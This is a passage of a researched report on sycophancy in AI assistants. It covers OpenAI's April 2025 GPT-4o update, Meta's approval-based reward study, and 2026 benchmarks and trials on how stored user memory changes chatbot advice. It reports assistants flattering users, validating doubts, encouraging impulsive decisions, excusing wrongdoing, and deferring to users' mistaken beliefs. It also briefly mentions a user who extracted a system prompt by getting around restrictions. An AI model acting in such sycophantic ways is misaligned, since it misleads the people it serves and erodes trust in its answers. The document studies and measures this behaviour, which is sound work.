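The study supports the approval prediction only in part. More weight on hearts produced more pleasing answers and lower helpfulness scores, as predicted. But the researchers attribute the loss of helpfulness partly to a fixed training budget, since training for hearts left less room to train for helpfulness. They found that the two were positively correlated in general, and that hearts conflicted more with safety, because people rarely give hearts to refusals, even correct ones. The helpfulness scores also came from a reward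 model, while the live test counted hearts and did not measure whether the replies were true. The heart model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would do little to prevent pleasant but false replies.

Han and colleagues recommend the middle version as a healthy balance, and suggest counting hearts only when a reply is already very helpful. They also used the heart model to evaluate other versions of the chatbot. Across ten of them, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users, so Meta could use it to block a release that people would like less. The researchers warn against using it alone for this, because it mainly measures positive tone.

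### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model, between May 2024 and the spring of 2025. The next update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

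OpenAI's early assessment is that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

The new model's scores on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests were generally good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results, the small group who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI gave the favourable test results more weight than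 the testers' impressions and released the model.

The A/B tests were a weak safeguard because they measured much the same thing as the new reward. The results OpenAI says it compares include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a model learns in training to win approval by flattering people, the flattery will show up as an improvement in a test that counts approval. Only the expert testers judged the answers by another standard and raised a doubt.

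The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company had decided this behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

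Romero (2025), in *ChatGPT's Excessive Sycophancy Has Set Off Everyone's Alarm Bells*, reproduces the model's instructions from before and after they were changed, as extracted by a user known for getting around chatbots' restrictions. The old instructions were to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe", while the new ones were to be direct and avoid flattery. If the extract is accurate, some of the agreeable behaviour may have come from the old instructions and would have appeared without any change in training.

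Memory was another possible cause. Two weeks before the update, ChatGPT had begun to draw on all of a paying user's past chats, so some people got the expanded memory and the new model at almost the same time. OpenAI found that "in some cases, user memory contributes to exacerbating the effects of sycophancy", but added that "we don’t have evidence that it broadly increases it". The company published no figures for either statement and did not say how it had looked for a broad effect.

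OpenAI dealt with the problem mainly by replacing the model, which suggests that the model was the main cause. This evidence is imperfect because the withdrawn update also changed how the model used memory. A cleaner test would have compared the old and new models, each with memory on and off. It would also have compared versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, since OpenAI changed several parts of the training at once.

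The incident shows that an update trained partly on user approval can make an assistant much more flattering, pass a large company's checks and reach the public. It is weaker evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone were responsible. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

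### Parakhin's account of memory and flattery

During the GPT-4o controversy, Mikhail Parakhin, a former head of Microsoft's Bing, told a different story about memory in posts on X. He wrote that when "we" first shipped memory, the plan was to let users see and edit the profiles the system had written about them. People reacted badly to entries such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", so the team hid the profiles. "Hence this batch of the extreme sycophancy RLHF," he added. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training on human ratings.

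The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* presents Parakhin's posts as an explanation of ChatGPT's behaviour. This is doubtful, because Parakhin had worked at Microsoft and the "we" in the posts more naturally refers to the team behind Bing's chatbot. Romero goes further and infers that OpenAI told its raters to reward flattery, but the posts do not establish this and OpenAI's own accounts do not mention it.

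Parakhin describes an indirect link between memory and flattery. Stored profiles upset people, so the company trained the model to flatter. According to another of the posts, turning memory off after that makes no difference, because the flattery is in the model's weights. The Decoder reports that Parakhin also said a separate, more candid model would be too expensive to maintain.

If this is right, comparing answers with memory on and off would miss one of memory's effects, since users without memory would get the flattering model too. But the account is one person's recollection in a few short posts, with no data. Hurt feelings also don't make flattery inevitable, because a company could tell its software to record Ruth's shoe size and race date but nothing about her personality.

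### Are assistants' objectives moving towards engagement?

Just over three months after the incident, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also said that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

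Return visits are a form of engagement, but they don't show why a user came back. Ruth may come back every day because the advice is good or because the assistant always tells her that her training is going brilliantly. Tracking visits is also different from setting a target for them, and both are different from training a model to increase them. The statement describes how OpenAI judges its product and does not list the rewards used in training.

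After the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI also promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should discourage flattery that people soon tire of. But it could also mean that reward is summed across sessions, which in the formal models gives a system an incentive to shift users' preferences. Much depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. Asking Ruth in October whether the advice helped her finish the race would reward different behavior from counting her visits in September.

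OpenAI's written rules have moved further away from rewarding approval. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* already aimed for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". The model should consider how a user might respond if shown overlooked consequences or given a chance to think again, but should not treat its guess about what they would decide as a decision they have made.

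Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new version also has a subsection on how the model should use conversations and memories to understand what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should use a person's history where it is relevant, without generalising too far from it or letting it override the details of a request. Under that rule, a note about barefoot shoes should not stop the assistant from suggesting cushioned ones when Ruth asks about her calf.

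Mowshowitz finds the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. A written rule affects a model only as far as training and testing enforce it. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released the sycophantic update. The company wrote afterwards that stating its goals is not enough without strong tests.

The practices companies have disclosed are closer to the recommender model than these statements are. Meta's researchers picked hearts partly because hearts predict return visits. They name retention as a signal to explore in future work, though they warn that such long-term outcomes are much harder to predict from individual replies. OpenAI compares patterns of use when it tests new models. Regularly keeping the most-used version would create the same kind of selection loop as in feeds, but OpenAI has not said how much weight it gives usage in these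 decisions.

There is less evidence for claims about OpenAI's motives. Romero argues that OpenAI wants to keep users by offering them companionship, and that it objected to how obvious the flattery had become. Goedecke, in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"*, calls sycophancy largely deliberate and compares it to interface tricks that keep people subscribed. Goedecke also blames public rankings in which people vote for the answer they prefer, since these give developers a reason to please voters whether or not they train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Neither writer has internal evidence about why OpenAI released the update. OpenAI withdrew it quickly despite favourable A/B tests, which counts against a simple plan to maximise approval, but a company that wanted subtler flattery would also have withdrawn it.

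Advertising gives companies more commercial reason to seek engagement. OpenAI has introduced advertising in ChatGPT, and Meta uses conversations with its assistant to target advertisements. Neither practice requires changing how the assistant answers. Meta could learn from a chat that Ruth needs new shoes and show her an advertisement on Instagram without changing the assistant's advice to her. Advertising would encourage flattery if a company began to reward answers that led to more chats, or chose between models on that basis.

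## Tests of models given stored user information

Researchers can test the agreement and narrowing predictions without training a model, by asking an existing one the same question with and without information about a user. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse but gave no figures. Researchers published figures on this kind of effect from several experiments in 2026.

### Two weeks of students' chats

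Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran the test closest to ordinary use. They recruited US college students who already used chatbots regularly, and analysed data from the 38 who completed the study. For two weeks, the students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT 4.1 Mini, in one long conversation. The students asked an average of 90 questions each (range 14 to 277).

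To see whether these histories would change a model's advice, the researchers took ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that all ten were. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any student might have sent them, and put them to five models. Each model answered without context and with three kinds of context:

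- the student's own chats from the two weeks;
- a memory profile that condensed those chats, together with an instruction to personalise;
- unrelated chats of the same total length, taken from a collection of machine-written conversations about facts and writing tasks.

GPT-4o then judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. If it did not, the answer counted as sycophantic. This standard is lenient, since an answer that mostly supports the user passes if it contains one mild criticism.

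| Model | Answers finding no fault, without context | Change with own chats | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

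Gemini 2.5 Pro excused the user in 30% of answers without a memory profile and in roughly three-quarters with one. The students' gender and politics made no detectable difference. How well a model could describe a student's personality did not matter either, although a recommender's selections should fit better as its picture of the user improves. The profiles seem to have made the models more deferential in general, without leading them to tailor their flattery to each student.

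Political answers differed in that adding students' chats made no significant difference on average. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini each explained a policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and taxes, and students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4. Students also rated how well each model could guess their politics from the chats, and explanations came closer to their views when the guess was better. Explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer for students whose politics a model guessed very accurately than for those whose politics it could not guess. Claude's guesses were at least somewhat accurate for 45% of students, and GPT 4.1 Mini's for 71%.

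The models mirrored a user's political views only when they could infer them, as a recommender would. But they excused bad behaviour whether or not they had an accurate picture of the user.

### Why unrelated chats and short profiles raised agreement

The unrelated chats contained nothing about the students, yet they raised agreement by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. Jain and colleagues call this surprising and did not test possible causes. The models may have continued the pattern in these chats, in which an assistant helps with request after request without objecting. Or the long context may have weakened habits learned in training, such as giving balanced advice. Length did impair Llama 4 Scout, which produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts. The researchers left these cases out of the analysis.

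Most of Gemini's 12-point rise with a student's own chats might have occurred with anyone's chats. Comparing memory on with memory off would make the whole rise look like an effect of personal information, so giving the model a stranger's notes is a better control.

The memory profiles held less information than the full chats but raised agreement much more in three of the five models. Jain and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from an instruction to personalise, which accompanied the profiles but not the full chats. Such instructions vary widely. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an "ordinary" version, which lets the model use a memory where it is relevant, and an "aggressive" one, which tells it always to look for a connection with the user's life.

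Condensing a chat can also remove the assistant's side of it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user stated a plausible mistake and an assistant politely corrected it. Three commercial memory systems then extracted notes from these chats. A model later answered a multiple-choice question in which one wrong option matched the user's mistake. The researchers counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any history switched to that option.

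With the full chat in its context, GPT-5.2 switched its answer on 5.7% of moral questions. With notes from the three systems, it switched on 41.2%, 34.3% and 18.1%. The rate rose far less on science and medical questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%. Most of the notes recorded what the user believed but left out the assistant's correction. If Ruth insists that barefoot shoes prevent injuries and the assistant disagrees, such a system may keep only her opinion.

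Two variations support this explanation. When the simulated user conceded the point, the rate under the worst system, Mem0, fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. When the user had been right, notes led models to correct their answers to between 72% and 87% of the moral questions they had previously got wrong. The models followed the notes toward both right and wrong answers, so the results depend heavily on what the memory system records.

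### PersistBench and the search for failures

In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for notes that would mislead models. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a few notes about an invented user, along with a question. Three models answered, and another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored how badly the notes had distorted the answers. The software then wrote variations on the pairs of notes and questions that had produced the most distortion, and tested these along with some new ones. The researchers checked the worst pairs on further models and added harmless notes, which brought the average to ten per user. Human reviewers removed unnatural examples.

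The finished test has 200 items for sycophancy, 200 for leakage and 100 in which a good answer needs the notes. In memory-induced sycophancy, the model defers to beliefs or traits recorded in the notes when a question calls for a neutral or factual answer. In leakage, notes about one part of life distort an answer about another, as would happen if Ruth's running injuries affected the assistant's advice on a job application. Each model answered every sycophancy and leakage item three times, and failed the item if any of the three answers was bad.

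| Model | Sycophancy failures | Leakage failures | Failures to use helpful notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 4% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 40% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5% | 18% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 59.5% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 100% | 86% | 5% |
| Median of 18 models | 97.8% | 53% | 16.5% |

These rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant misleads people in ordinary use. The researchers kept the questions that models handled worst, and counting an item as failed if any of three answers is bad raises the rates further. A model that gave a bad answer one time in four, independently each time, would fail 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the items, about the same as GPT-5.2. The selection also makes it hard to accept Pulipaka and colleagues' view that the sycophancy items come close to the real risk. The test is better evidence that notes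 can cause the problem. Removing the notes reduced sycophancy substantially, and replacing them with another user's notes cut leakage by a factor of 2 to 12.

### PRISK and the narrowing of advice

In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both predictions with a framework called PRISK. Each test user had a profile of ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences, and a set of invented past chats. Thirteen models answered questions with no stored user information, with the profile only, with passages retrieved from the chats only, and with both.

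To measure narrowing, the researchers combined 50 profiles with 100 open-ended requests for advice. For each request they pooled the options that models had suggested to any user, about 20 in all, and marked the ones that would be useful to each person. The main score is:

useful-item recall = useful options in the answer / all options useful to that user

Suppose ten options would help Ruth's calf. If an answer written without her profile mentions nine of them, it scores 90%, while one written with her profile that mentions only four scores 40%. PRISK also scores resistance to sycophancy from 0 to 100, based on a model's judgement of how far an answer drifts towards the user's preferences.

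| Model | Recall: no information | Recall: profile | Recall: past chats | Resistance: no information | Resistance: profile | Resistance: past chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.5 | 46.9 | 85.1 | 99.5 | 64.6 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4 | 34.2 | 66.4 | 76.2 | 10.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.2 | 40.1 | 46.4 | 49.0 | 1.2 | 52.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 37.0 | 54.4 | 55.1 | 0.9 | 44.8 |
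| Qwen3-32B | 77.8 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 100 | 46.5 | 58.0 |

A profile lowered both scores in all 13 models, usually by more than past chats did. However, recall falls with every omission, so an answer that picks the best four options and explains them scores lower than a bare list of nine. OpenAI's wildlife-themed plan for Singapore would probably lose points too.

Wang and colleagues compared how often a useful option was omitted for people with a given attribute and for everyone else. The gaps varied with gender, age and physical health, a pattern more troubling than the number of omissions. The researchers conclude that personalisation amplified stereotypes. Sampson and Bogen had predicted this kind of narrowing, which can occur without a feedback loop.

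The size of the effect is uncertain. In the main results, a profile cut recall by 27 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model. In the researchers' statistical analysis of 200 user-question pairs, the estimated cut is 0.055, or 5.5 points if the scale runs from 0 to 1. Both results show a decrease, but their sizes are hard to reconcile.

*OP-Bench* (2026) reports a related effect, in which memory makes a model's answers to related questions more similar. Neither this effect nor recall shows whether ten runners, each with different notes, would get more varied advice as a group than ten runners with none.

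### How an old suggestion can crowd out its correction

In all these tests the notes stay the same while the model answers, so no feedback loop can form. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied systems that save their own answers as new memories, which makes a loop possible. They define memory echo as the extra exposure old information gains through repeated processing, without new evidence for it.

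In one of their shopping tasks, a user asks for low-carb frozen vegetables. The memory contains an older recommendation for a keto bar, a low-carb snack. The error builds up as follows:

1. The software searches the memory and retrieves the keto-bar recommendation.
2. It saves a record of the interaction, which repeats the recommendation.
3. Later searches find the original and the copy, and the software saves more copies.
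4. A verified correction enters the memory, but as a single record among several about keto bars.
5. The model reads a list dominated by the old suggestion and chooses the wrong product.

Li, Yao and colleagues measure the old suggestion's share of the retrieved list, giving more weight to higher positions. The record in position r has a weight of 1 / log₂(r + 1), so five positions have weights of 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39, which add up to 2.95. Suppose the correction comes first and four keto-bar records fill the other positions. Their share is 1.95 / 2.95 = 66%. With only one keto-bar record, in second place, it would be 21%. (The full measure also reduces a record's weight if its wording differs from the original.)

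The main experiment used 190 questions and four memory systems. For each question, the researchers planted an old, wrong answer and created three histories. In one, the software only stored the answer. In another, it also retrieved the answer six times. In the third, it retrieved the answer six times and saved a new record each time. The researchers then added the same correction to every history.

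DeepSeek V4 Flash answered correctly 98% of the time with either history that had no copies. With copies, its accuracy fell to between 64% and 68%, and it gave the old answer in about a fifth of cases. The old answer's share of the list stayed at roughly two-thirds through 30 further searches. Retrieval alone did no harm, so saving the copies caused the damage.

This is the closest match to a recommender loop in the research on assistants, because a suggestion is more likely to appear again once it has been made. But the process does not reward engagement or require anyone's tastes to change, so copies of the keto bar suggestion would accumulate even if the user ignored it every time.

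The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in real products. The researchers planted the errors, and some were absurd, such as "20" as a user's former surname. The copies also repeated the old answer explicitly for future use. A system that revises one entry, as ChatGPT's memory now does with dated plans, might create fewer copies than one that keeps adding records.

### Personalisation and sycophancy

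A model that ignored its stored notes about the user would pass every test of sycophancy but be useless as a personal assistant. Whether using those notes is personalisation or sycophancy depends on what the user asks for. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem into five tasks. A model should not treat a user's belief as evidence for a fact, apply a preference outside its proper scope, or let a preference override verified evidence. It should notice when a newer preference has replaced an older one, and use a valid preference when the user wants a recommendation.

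One way to apply this is to reverse the note and ask whether the answer ought to change. If Ruth's notes said she preferred cushioned shoes, the assistant should suggest different pairs, but its account of what is known about barefoot running and injuries should stay the same. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of test on questions that called for a neutral answer. When they reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers switched to the opposite side.

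The test is harder to apply where facts and values mix. An explanation of tax policy that starts from a student's concerns may be clearer to that student without being less accurate, but it becomes a distortion if it leaves out the main objection. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when such mirroring is excessive involves a value judgement, and their ratings measured only how close an explanation came to the student's views. In the PRISK study, human raters did not find answers correspondingly less useful as measured distortion increased. This does not show that the distortion was harmless, because raters can find an answer useful because it pleases them.

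### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Improvement | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Show the model only notes very similar to the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful notes rose from 20% to 97% |
| Have a second model choose the notes (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Leakage fell from 50% to 31% | Sycophancy hardly changed; failures to use helpful notes rose from 19% to 27% |
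| Tell the model to use memory with caution (Xiang and colleagues) | Up to 31.6 points better when notes conflict with evidence | 13 to 21 points worse at useful personalisation |
| Have the model first consider whether it needs the notes (Wang and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 mini's resistance score rose from 20.3 to 48.0 | Still far below its score of 99.5 without notes; recall rose only from 39.1% to 45.4% |
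| Store summaries that include the assistant's replies (Bensal and colleagues) | Switches to the user's wrong moral answer fell from 41.0% to 12.8% | No loss on a separate memory test, but the summaries have no way to reconcile old claims with new ones |
| Use one record per original source and drop those a correction has replaced (Li, Yao and colleagues) | Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% | Accuracy in travel planning fell from 78.5% to 69.0% |

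Strict filters and general warnings mostly replace one failure with another. A similarity filter removes Ruth's note about her shoes when she asks about her calf, unless the note mentions running pain. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average performance by 10 to 28 points, apparently because the model reaffirmed an answer that the notes had already influenced.

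The two remedies that changed how the memory system handles its records did better. Summaries that included both sides of the chat reduced errors without making the memory less useful, and Bensal and colleagues conclude that the problem is how current systems extract notes, rather than memory itself. With the provenance method of Li, Yao and colleagues, however, accuracy dropped from 37.8% to 21.2% when the correction was missing or unreliable, because the software had removed the old information without a reliable replacement.

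Better instructions can help too. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine a prompt by trial and error. The resulting prompt told models to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as facts. It achieved a better balance than telling models to ignore most notes.

### How far to trust model judges

Most of these results depend on one model marking another's answers. In Jain and colleagues' study, the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300. Random mistakes by the judge would make the measured rise in agreement with users too small, but a systematic mistake, such as taking a warm, personal tone for approval, could make it too large.

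In PersistBench, Kimi K2 Thinking guided the search for difficult items and also scored the final test, so the items are fitted to how that model scores failures. On a sample of leakage answers, it gave the same score out of five as the median human rater only 56% of the time. Human and automated rankings of eight models had a correlation of about 0.9, which makes the order of the models more trustworthy than the reported percentages. The human check in PRISK was weaker because annotators saw the judge's score and reasoning before deciding whether both were sound. They approved between 84% and 90% of the time.

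Bensal and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. Their result is therefore the strongest support for the agreement prediction, although the users were simulated and the large effect appeared only on moral questions.

### Differences between models

Every model in PersistBench received the same notes and instructions, yet leakage ranged from 4% to 91%, so the gap must come from differences between the models. Size is an unlikely cause, because larger models in the same family did no better. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage either. Training is the most plausible explanation for why some models defer to memory more than others, though developers publish too little about it for outsiders to identify which part matters.

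A model can read a user's profile without excusing that user more often, as GPT 5.1 did. The later GPT-5.4, however, lost most of its resistance to sycophancy in PRISK when it had a profile. The two tests used different questions and instructions, so the results do not establish that the newer model is worse. Developers could also train directly for good use of memory, for example with a reward model based on human preferences, the subject of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Depending on what the raters prefer, such training could teach a model when to ignore a stored note or how to flatter more skilfully.

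GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests of agreement and narrowing, though both companies have since released others. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes the later Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but it measures how well models use personal information, and the best score was 53.7%. A higher score would not imply less sycophancy, because using personal information well and avoiding sycophancy were only weakly related in PersistBench. In that test, Gemini 3 Pro used helpful notes in 96% of cases but failed every sycophancy item.

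The researchers also had to supply the notes themselves, because developers do not open the memory features of their consumer products to this kind of testing. A product may extract better notes than the systems in these experiments, or add instructions that make the model more or less deferential.

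## Randomised trials with people

The predictions about dependence and belief shifts concern the people who read an assistant's answers, so testing them requires volunteers, repeated conversations and random assignment. Tests of models with stored notes show only how the answers change. Two large trials have randomly assigned people to an assistant with or without memory. Other experiments varied how agreeable, friendly or persuasive an assistant was, mostly without giving it memory, so they help show how many of the feared effects can arise without memory.

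### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked people to talk to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They set a topic for each day, such as personal boundaries or a difficult conversation the participant needed to have. They analysed data from 992 people who completed all five sessions.

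All participants first completed a questionnaire about their personality, values, work, hobbies and goals. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. In the memory group, software summarised the conversations so far at the end of each day and added the summary to the model's context the next day. In the survey group, the model had a summary of the questionnaire from the start. In the control group, the model had neither summary. The survey group helps to separate the effects of being remembered from the effects of personal information in general, which comparing memory on with memory off cannot do.

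Both personalised groups rated the model as much more tailored to them than the control group did (d = 0.67 for memory and 0.79 for the survey, where d is a difference in standard deviations). So if memory had no effect on another outcome, it was not because participants hadn't noticed the tailoring.

Memory had no detectable effect on how close people felt to the model. After each session, participants rated their closeness by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, representing themselves and the AI, that overlapped to different degrees. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a session without memory and by 0.03 points more with it (d = 0.03), a difference indistinguishable from zero. Averaged over the five days, closeness was 4.16 in the control group, 4.18 in the memory group and 4.22 in the survey group. The standard errors imply that memory's true effect on that average lies between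 roughly −0.23 and +0.28 points, so the trial rules out a large effect over five days but not a small one.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They offered 10 cents for each physically possible use and a $2 bonus if the whole list was valid. An assistant suggested 20 uses. Ten were possible, such as resetting a router, and ten were not, such as extending a wifi signal. People in the memory group accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did (d = 0.05).

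They did accept about 0.5 more of the possible suggestions (d = 0.17). This result was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct it for their many comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. Accepting a good suggestion also earned money, so the result is as consistent with sensible trust as with dependence.

The results on disclosure depended on the measure. Participants in all groups said that their conversations became deeper and more intimate over the five days, at about the same rate. A language model also counted the opinions, feelings, experiences and personal facts in their messages. These counts rose in every group, but faster with memory (d = 0.08 a session). The difference in the average count, 3.34 against 3.04, narrowly missed significance after correction. People may tell a model with memory more without noticing, which would give it more to remember and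 could start a feedback loop, but five days is too short to tell whether the growth would continue.

Some results did not fit the dependence prediction. By the end, participants overall had become more accepting of people seeking advice, care and friendship from chatbots. But the memory group was less accepting than the control group of people seeking advice (d = −0.23) and care (d = −0.16) from them. These results were also exploratory.

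Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice, while the survey group did not. They suggest that a model that recalls earlier conversations seems more human, which makes it easier to treat as a substitute for a person. But memory cannot explain the drop, because comfort also fell in the control group, whose model recalled nothing.

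### Why people resisted advice on the first day

After the first session, people in the memory group were less willing than the control group to act on the model's advice (d = −0.35). There had been no earlier conversation to summarise at that point, so this difference is not evidence that memory puts people off.

Akbulut and colleagues give a better explanation in a footnote. The models in the memory and survey groups had the same instructions on how to personalise, which the control group's model lacked. The instructions were to give very few generic answers, work relevant details into suggestions and match the user's tone. A model that tries to personalise its advice with no information about the user might well give worse advice.

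The researchers nevertheless suggest that people resisted a model that seemed to know them before they had built any rapport with it. This could explain the result in the survey group, whose model had information about them and whose willingness was lower by a similar amount (d = −0.41), but not in the memory group, whose model had no stored information. Both groups shared the instructions, so the instructions are the simpler explanation for the lower willingness in both.

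The problem affects the rest of the trial, because the two groups had different instructions every day. Changes over time are a fairer test of memory, since the stored summary grew while the instructions stayed the same. Willingness to act on advice rose by 0.08 points a session in the control group and by 0.02 points more with memory, a difference that is again indistinguishable from zero. A future trial could avoid the problem by giving one group the instructions to personalise along with a stranger's summary.

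### Four weeks with memory on or off

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a longer and larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Hannah Rose Kirk had also led the 2024 paper on the risks of personalised alignment, and the trial could test some of the concerns raised there.

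The trial randomly varied the model's memory, the topic of conversation and the model's disposition. For half the participants, the model had daily and weekly summaries of their earlier conversations and was instructed to use them. Half of all participants discussed their emotions and personal lives, while the others debated UK policy. The model's disposition, meaning how it tends to behave towards everyone, ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

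They controlled disposition with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers trained another list, v, on pairs of friendly and distant answers, so that adding v to the activations made friendly answers more likely. During conversations, the software changed the activations at one stage of the model as follows:

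new activations = old activations + λ × v

The trial used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The model behaved normally at λ = 0. Positive values made it claim feelings and experiences, tell jokes and show interest in a lasting relationship, while negative values made it more impersonal. One advantage of steering over written instructions is that users find it much harder to talk the model out of the resulting personality.

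The next table compares the average effects of memory and disposition. The right-hand column contrasts the two positive settings with the two negative ones.

| Outcome (0–100 scales, except health) | Memory on, compared with off | Relationship-seeking, compared with relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | No detectable effect | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | No detectable effect | +5.4 |
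| How helpful it was | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | +3.0 | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI assistants seem | +4.5 | +11.0 |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Memory had a small effect on how much people saw the AI as a friend (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.5 points), about a fifth as large as the effect of disposition. On average, people still saw the AI more as a tool than as a friend. Kirk and colleagues add that memory improved some signs of a closer relationship but mostly had no effect. This fits the five-day trial, which found no effect on closeness but could have missed one this small.

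People could tell that the model remembered them. When asked whether the model seemed to remember earlier conversations, the memory group gave an average score of 83.6 out of 100, and the group without memory gave 33.0. But among people whose model had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking model rated it 13.2 points more personalised than others did. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this illusion of personalisation may explain why real memory added so little. If so, people who say they like being remembered may partly be responding to warmth.

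The comparison with disposition sets deliberately warm models against deliberately cold ones, but commercial assistants differ less than that. The researchers estimated that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the test model with λ = 0.28. Memory was either on or off, as it is in a real product, so the table compares a realistic change in memory with an exaggerated change in disposition.

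### Fading appeal and growing attachment

Dependence can develop when people want something more even as they like it less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people rated the AI, and wanting mainly by how sad people felt when the week's conversations ended.

In the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was about 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. Sadness at the end of the week, however, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and more steeply with relationship-seeking models. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by those models. Moderate friendliness (λ = 0.5) was the most effective setting for both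 appeal and attachment, since stronger friendliness seemed to put people off.

The increase in sadness came mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access to the AI. This is still a sign of attachment, but not of a steady build-up over the month. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye. The average difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not significant, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

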